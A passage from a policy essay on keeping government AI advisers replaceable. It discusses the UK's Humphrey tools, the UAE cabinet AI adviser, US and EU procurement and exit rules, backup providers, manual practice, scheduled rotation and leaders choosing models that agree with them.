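| 1 | 10% | 39% | 45% |

The early steps towards standardisation greatly reduce the total risk because they stop the blatant violations. Later steps add little deterrence and make the review easier to learn, so the total risk rises again. The risk of abuse within the rules also grows with the share of decisions that go through the system. With fully standardised review in this example, the chance of such abuse reaches 20% when the system handles about 45% of decisions. With *s* at 0.5, it reaches 20% at about 89%.

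In an extension of the model, Peterson separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what happened, from standardisation that helps insiders predict what will pass. More auditability either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, while more standardisation of this kind either raises it or leaves it unchanged. But real reforms tend to increase both at once. Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should keep fewer records.

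The model may also explain why governments find adoption hard to undo. A budget crisis might push an agency to expand its AI procedures faster than anyone can build safeguards. When the crisis ends, a well-meaning government inherits procedures that already deliver services. It keeps the audit trail and rebuilds some of the riskier parts, but stops when the remaining danger no longer seems to justify the next repair. The agency ends up safer than it was at the height of the crisis but less safe than if it had designed the system in calmer times.

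All of this is theory. Peterson predicts that governments will only partly reverse crisis expansions, and that contested decisions will more often pass review after a change of leader in heavily automated agencies. He doesn't test either prediction with data. He also accepts that clearer rules might shrink the grey area that a bad leader exploits. If they shrink it fast enough, the late rise in risk disappears.

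Peterson expects the model's effect to be weaker where AI only advises, since a leader who can ignore a recommendation has little reason to manipulate it. The effect could return if other people treat the recommendation as permission. For example, if a finance ministry forwards only the requests that its AI adviser marks as compliant, departments will soon learn to word their requests so that the adviser approves them.

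### Britain's "Humphrey" tools

The British government named its set of AI tools for civil servants after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the official in the television comedy *Yes Minister* who often steers his minister. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* describes four tools announced at the January 2025 launch. Consult sorts the public's responses to government consultations, work that used to take months and cost about £100,000 each time. Parlex analyses decades of parliamentary debates, Lex helps with legal research, and Redbox prepares briefings.

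No law gives Humphrey a role in government, so ministers or senior officials could stop using it by an ordinary administrative decision. The loss would depend on the tool. Parlex draws on public debates and Lex on the law, so another system could use the same material. Consult's analysis would remain available alongside the original responses if the department kept both. Redbox is closest to a minister's adviser, because officials use it to write briefings that may influence her decisions. If a department removed it, the finished briefings would stay in the files, but officials might lose saved instructions and would have to adjust to another way of working.

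Humphrey's users are civil servants, most of whom stay when the government changes. A new minister would therefore inherit both the tools and the people who know how to use them. That makes the handover easier, and officials are well placed to notice if an old instruction no longer suits the new government. It also means the papers convention would have to cover anything left in Redbox from a previous minister's briefings.

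Ministers also need to know whether such a tool is worth keeping, but evaluations can come late. The Department for Business and Trade tried Redbox between December 2024 and March 2025 and published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026. In the eighteen months between the end of the trial and publication, providers released several new generations of models. A minister who took office at the start of the trial and served for two years would have had only about two months left to act on the findings.

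### The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) decided in June 2025 to make the National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The system was also to advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* still describes it as an advisory member of these boards.

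On 2 September 2026, the cabinet added a more specialised system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 AI assistants assess the likely effects of proposed policies and laws, compare them with practice abroad and recommend what to do, according to state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026). The assistants draw on an approved set of sources. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system will also connect each new topic with relevant past cabinet decisions.

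A new minister could therefore ask the AI adviser what the cabinet decided about water prices five years ago and get an answer before the meeting starts. The adviser would also describe her own proposal in terms of what earlier ministers had chosen. This may save her from repeating a mistake, or it may make a good new idea look like a departure from settled policy. Whoever approves the adviser's list of sources considerably influences which happens, so a minister who distrusted the advice would do well to ask for the list.

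The emirate of Abu Dhabi uses a separate system for its own government. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the system analyses proposals and writes summaries, and that members can trace every output and decision back to the original documents. Tracing lets a newcomer check whether a summary is fair to its sources, but it doesn't show which documents the system left out.

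The UAE cabinet could probably remove its AI advisers the same way it brought them in, without anyone having to win an election or persuade a hostile legislature. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced the first system's membership with the President's approval, and the cabinet approved the second system. Sheikh Mohammed has been prime minister since 2006, so it may be some time before a new leader inherits the system. Individual ministers change more often, but one minister can't dismiss an adviser that serves the whole cabinet.

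The government around the cabinet would be much harder to change back. In April 2026, the UAE set a two-year target to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Ministerial Development Council became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which supervises the expansion and reviews policies before they reach the cabinet, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* reports that a new federal authority for AI and data followed in June. If the cabinet dropped its 32 assistants, it would still receive proposals from ministries that had used AI to write them.

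The UAE is also making individual models easier to replace. On 25 November, the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform with a single point of access for federal bodies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026). The government wants at least 90% of its agentic AI to run on secure government infrastructure. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* reported two days later that 17 partners were joining the platform. If FedAI works as planned, the government could drop one partner's model and send the same work to another's. But the shared tools would also make it cheaper for every ministry to depend on AI, which would make it harder to return the work to people.

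UAE officials stress that the cabinet's AI system only advises. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), specialists from a national training programme said it would not replace ministers' judgement, and one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for rules on transparency, validation and accountability as its role grows. The distinction between advising and deciding may become harder to maintain. At the September meeting, the cabinet also approved a procedure for issuing its decisions with the help of agentic AI, partly "to ensure work continuity". If ministers come to rely on that procedure between meetings, removing the adviser would change how the cabinet makes decisions as well as where it gets its information.

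## Which rules could keep an AI adviser replaceable?

Several obstacles can make an AI adviser hard to replace, so an institution that wants to keep its adviser replaceable needs several remedies. For example, a law that forces a provider to hand over a minister's records would not help analysts who have forgotten how to read spending requests. The table matches the main remedies to the obstacles they reduce.

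| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A right to export data | Rebuilding the record of past work | Rewriting prompts, retraining staff |
| Early notice that a model will be withdrawn | Rushed testing | The testing itself |
| Later prices fixed in the first contract | Overcharging of customers who can't leave | All the work of moving |
| A second provider kept in use | Approvals, connections, prompt rewriting | Lost human skill |
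| Regular work without the AI | Lost human skill | Moving to another model |
| Replacement on a fixed date | The present provider's advantage | The cost of every changeover |

### Lock-in terms in American contracts

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued the main American rule, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). It requires contract terms that "reduce the risk that switching vendors could become cost-prohibitive". It lists "vendor knowledge transfers, data and model portability", rights to code and models produced under the contract, and "transparency in licensing and pricing".

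Knowledge transfer means the vendor teaches agency staff how the system works so they can explain it to a successor. Data portability makes it easier to rebuild the record of past work. Model portability probably helps less than its name suggests, because a company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to hand over the weights. Transparent pricing doesn't prevent a steep rise at renewal, as agencies with $1 contracts found.

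In an earlier, more detailed memo, M-24-18, OMB (2024) wanted vendors to document whatever an agency would need to switch providers, train agency staff under a written plan, and charge no fee for taking data away. Vendors also couldn't stop agencies from telling each other what they paid. These terms applied "where relevant and practicable", which gave agencies considerable discretion.

M-25-22 replaced that memo and dropped its ban on exit fees, a change that matters less for a text archive than for satellite images. When agencies compare bids, they can still reward vendors for offering documentation that would help a successor. They can also still share negotiated prices through an internal website, but the newer memo doesn't forbid contract terms that prevent this.

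The rules apply to contracts solicited on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewal options that agencies exercise after that date. They exempt intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so they would not have covered the classified systems on which the Pentagon ran Claude.

M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter, using data that the vendor can't see. Agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using it, such as higher costs or worse performance. These checks help a leader estimate how much better a rival would be, which is the *g* in the formula for tolerated loss. But the memo doesn't require agencies to practise leaving a vendor. It tells them to work out the transfer of data with the vendor once they have decided not to extend the contract, so they may not discover that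 an export is unusable until after that decision.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies comply, because the memo's list of required actions doesn't include reporting what their contracts contain. The health department's stopgap contract for Claude is a discouraging sign, since the department justified it by citing the need for continuity. The memo may not have applied to the department's original order, though, because GSA negotiated the $1 offer before the new terms took effect.

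### GSA's new clause

On 28 September 2026, after two drafts, GSA issued a standard contract clause that makes parts of this policy binding on companies that sell AI to the government. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October and that contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It covers products in which a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an important feature. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including terms users accept with a click.

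The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set a high standard for exporting data. An agency had to be able to move its conversations, documents and custom knowledge bases to another system and reconstruct them there, with the relationships between items intact. Without those relationships, a minister who wants to know why her department refused to build a bridge might find a folder of old cost estimates but not learn which one led to the refusal.

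BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to revise the portability and notice duties. The final clause still requires vendors to support export and migration in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that materially impair a move, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

GSA also weakened its plan for model withdrawals. The March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause gives a contractor five business days to pass on a provider's notice that it is withdrawing a model, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to the successor. If Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, an agency that buys Claude through a contractor may have only about 53 days to prepare.

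When a contract ends, contractors must delete government data and anything they customised for the agency, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups. The contracting officer can order an exception. Deletion protects confidential information but makes a dismissal harder to reverse and leaves less evidence for a later inquiry into the adviser's work. The Legal 500 therefore recommends arranging exports and deletion before the contract is awarded. An agency would be wise to load the export into another system and check it before the contractor deletes the original.

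The clause may not last in this form. GSA issued it as a deviation from its ordinary regulations and can withdraw it or make it permanent after another round of public comment.

### Exit rules for banks and cloud customers

Financial regulators already require plans for leaving important suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms. If a digital service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave its provider without disrupting its own business or harming the service its customers receive. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer the service and its data, and make sure the plan is "sufficiently tested". The contract must also provide a transition period during which the old provider keeps supplying the service.

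The act requires firms to consider a decline in a supplier's service as well as its collapse. This is useful for AI advisers because a leader may need to leave a provider whose model still works but has fallen behind.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act defines digital services broadly enough to include a hosted AI model, though the exit duties depend on how a firm uses it. A bank would probably need an exit plan if it relied on a model to assess loan applications, but probably not if it used the same model to tidy up emails. European supervisors' first list of critical technology suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many firms can reach AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

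The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, has had similar expectations since March 2022. It distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", for example after a provider fails. Firms need plans for both. They can choose their method, as long as their important services continue.

By this distinction, the Pentagon's exit was closer to planned than stressed. The order was sudden, but the department kept using Claude for months while it arranged a replacement. In a stressed exit, it would have had to do without Claude from the first day of the war with Iran.

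Neither set of rules requires a bank to switch suppliers as a test. Staff might test a plan for switching by talking through each step, which could reveal a missing contract term. They would be less likely to discover that one department keeps three hundred prompts in personal folders.

The EU Data Act puts more of the burden on the supplier, and it helps public bodies as well as companies. Since September 2025, cloud providers have had to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. The transition can last up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. A difficult switch could therefore take nine months, longer than the Pentagon took to replace Claude. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself.

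A hosted AI model arguably counts as a cloud service under the act, because customers reach it over a network and share the computers that run it. The right to export data covers what customers put in and what their use generates, but not the provider's trade secrets. A ministry could therefore recover its questions and the model's answers, but not the model's weights. The act also requires providers to give more help with moving basic computing infrastructure than with moving finished software. It doesn't guarantee that a new AI adviser will do the work as well as the old one, or require a rehearsal of the switch.

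### Keeping a second provider in use

An institution that works with two providers at once can complete many of the approvals and software connections before it needs to switch. GSA did a version of this early on. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that the agency's internal chatbot offered models from all three companies. The Pentagon also moved to several models after relying on Claude alone.

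A second model isn't much of a backup if nobody uses it. The finance minister's office could send 40 of its 400 spending requests to the second model in every round, so that staff would keep its prompts up to date and learn where it makes mistakes. If both models assessed the same 40 requests, an analyst could check the ones where their answers differed, and over time the office would learn which model was better.

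The main objection to a second provider is cost. Suppose it costs 3% of the value of the AI's advice each month and reduces the cost of a later switch from six months' value to two. Over three years, the ministry pays about 1.1 months' value for the backup and saves four months' value if it switches. On average, the backup saves money if the chance of switching in that time is above 27%. These figures are invented, but they show why a backup may be worthwhile for a system that drafts answers to parliament and wasteful for one that summarises newsletters.

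The calculation omits a second benefit. A minister with 24 months left in office would now tolerate a shortfall of only about 8%, down from 25%, so her present provider has more reason to behave well even if she never leaves that provider.

Two models offer the ministry less protection if both come through the same intermediary than if they come separately, as Cursor's users found when the company changed owners. Because models from different companies share many errors, a second provider protects better against losing access than against bad advice.

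### Practising without the AI

Regular work without AI is the only remedy in the table that keeps it possible to give the work back to people. The minister could have analysts read 40 spending requests each quarter before they see the system's ranking. At three hours per request, this would take 480 hours a year, or about a quarter of one analyst's time.

The exercise would also measure how much capacity the office had lost. If requests that used to take three hours now take four, reading all 400 requests would take 1,600 hours instead of 1,200. Two remaining analysts would need 20 weeks, so the minister would know that her exit plan required more staff.

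It is uncertain how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next.

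Flying differs from policy analysis, but the result is still a reason to avoid easy rehearsals. An analyst who spends a day copying figures into a spreadsheet isn't practising the judgement that the AI has taken over. To practise that, she needs to decide which forecast to believe and defend her choice to a colleague.

The office should occasionally turn the whole system off for a day or two. This will reveal dependencies that a sampling exercise would miss, such as another department's weekly report that can't be produced without the AI's output. The health department had an unplanned test of this kind when President Trump banned Claude, and could have used it to prepare for the end of its contract a few months later. The first planned shutdown should happen in a quiet week, with someone ready to turn the system back on.

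### Replacing the adviser on a fixed date

When an institution adopts an AI adviser, it could also decide to replace it after a fixed number of months. Switching would use up some of the advice's value, depending on how often the institution switches and how hard each changeover is. The table shows the share lost.

| Months between replacements | Switching costs six months' value | Switching costs one month's value |
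|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 8% |
| 24 | 25% | 4% |
| 36 | 17% | 3% |
| 60 | 10% | 2% |

If each switch loses six months of an AI adviser's value, replacing the adviser every 36 months gives up 6/36, or about 17%, of that value. Few leaders would accept that loss to guard against a problem they might never have. The loss falls to about 3% if each switch takes away only one month's value. Scheduled replacement therefore makes sense mainly after an institution has reduced how much it loses by switching.

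With a fixed replacement date, an institution has less reason to put off switching to a better adviser, because it will have to switch anyway. Suppose a minister has a year left in office and switching loses six months of the new adviser's value. With no scheduled replacement, she should keep the current adviser unless it is more than 50% worse than the new one. But if the department is due to replace it in six months, that loss will fall within her term either way, so even a slightly better adviser is worth adopting now.

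The department has to think further ahead, because replacing an adviser early also starts the next 36-month period six months sooner. This uses up a sixth of a changeover, which equals one month's value, so an early switch is worthwhile if the present adviser would fall short by more than about 17% during those six months.

The rule works only if the department can't simply reappoint the present provider. If it could, the incumbent would keep its advantage, because the department would still lose six months' value only by switching. Congress avoided this problem with FBI directors by limiting each to a single term. A milder rule would let the incumbent compete, but require it to start from the exported records and go through the same tests and approvals as its rivals. The department would then lose most of that value whichever provider won.

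European law already requires something similar for auditors. Listed companies, banks and insurers generally have to change their audit firm after ten years, though countries can allow longer under certain conditions. The old firm can't return for four years. American law makes the lead partner on an audit rotate after five years but lets the firm stay. The American rule resembles changing the model version but keeping the provider. It brings in a new reviewer at a lower cost than changing firms, but does little for a client who distrusts the firm.

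One objection to rotation is that it discards a working system. If the best successor is 5% worse than the present adviser, replacement every 36 months loses about 22% of the advice's value in the first period instead of 17%. The new system will also make unfamiliar mistakes, and staff may mishandle confidential data during each changeover.

The tested system won't last anyway. The model versions in the earlier table lasted 12 to 26 months, so a department has to test a replacement every year or two. It could schedule a change of provider for one of those occasions to avoid repeating some of the work. It could also change providers one office at a time, so that a bad successor doesn't affect the whole department. But this doesn't justify replacing an excellent adviser when switching is still very expensive.

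A fixed date also gives the provider less reason to offer a cheap first contract, because it can't overcharge a dependent customer later. In the earlier example, the ministry would pay $10 million each year instead of $4 million and then $16 million. A provider that knows it must leave may also neglect faults in its last few months. Allowing it to compete again after sitting out one period would give it some reason to keep working well until it leaves.

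### Choosing a model because it agrees

A leader who can easily change AI advisers might keep changing them until one agrees with her. Suppose each available model has a 20% chance of endorsing her plan to close a hospital. If five models judge the plan independently, the chance that at least one endorses it is 67%. The real chance is probably lower because models share many tendencies. But she could also get the answer she wants without changing providers, by rewording the question.

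The argument that tenure protects candour also applies to AI advisers. The press will probably report it if a minister dismisses four economists, but she could try four models in a morning without anyone outside her office noticing. Providers that want to keep government customers would also have a reason to train models that agree with the people in power.

Federal rules on model neutrality address part of this danger. An executive order of July 2025 set out two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that agencies buy, and in December OMB's memo M-26-04 explained how to write them into contracts. Models should be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements. But the order permits such judgements when the user asks for them. A minister could tell a model that complies with the order to make the best case for closing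 the hospital, and then present the result as advice.

GSA's clause was one attempt to apply the principles. The March draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft removed that example but kept the ban on dogma, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version replaced most of this with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

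The final wording is better suited to an adviser that may have to disappoint its leader. If a minister complains about an unwelcome budget forecast, the provider can point to the adviser's accuracy. Accuracy is less helpful when she asks whether to close a hospital, because two accurate advisers could weigh the savings against patients' longer journeys differently.

Agencies also keep considerable power over the model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can test it for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. The March draft let the government keep its tests secret. BSA objected to undisclosed standards and wanted GSA to use widely available methods.

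An agency has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a provider that knows them can train its model to pass. But secrecy also lets the agency reject a model for disagreeing with its leaders and claim that the model was biased. The provider would struggle to prove otherwise, and its competitors would learn to make their models more agreeable.

The rules on costs could have made this worse. Under the March draft, a vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of removing its system if the agency dropped it for breaching the neutrality principles, but not if the agency dropped it for repeated errors. Agencies would therefore have found it cheaper to remove a system for breaching neutrality than for poor performance. The final clause caps a vendor's liability for these costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the value of the affected order.

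To keep leaders from switching to whichever model agrees with them, it would be better to have someone else choose the adviser than to lock leaders in to one. Leaders who are locked in can still reword their questions or ignore the answers. An auditor or a permanent official could write the questions used to test the models before seeing any answers, and keep those questions secret from the providers. The office could also record every model it consulted on a major decision. If four models opposed closing a hospital and one supported it, a later inquiry would then find all five.

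A fixed replacement date would also help, because the adviser would be replaced at the end of its term even if the minister liked its advice. She could still dismiss it earlier, as happened to James Comey despite the FBI director's ten-year term limit. To prevent that, she would have to give written reasons for an early replacement, though she could suspend a dangerous system immediately and explain afterwards.
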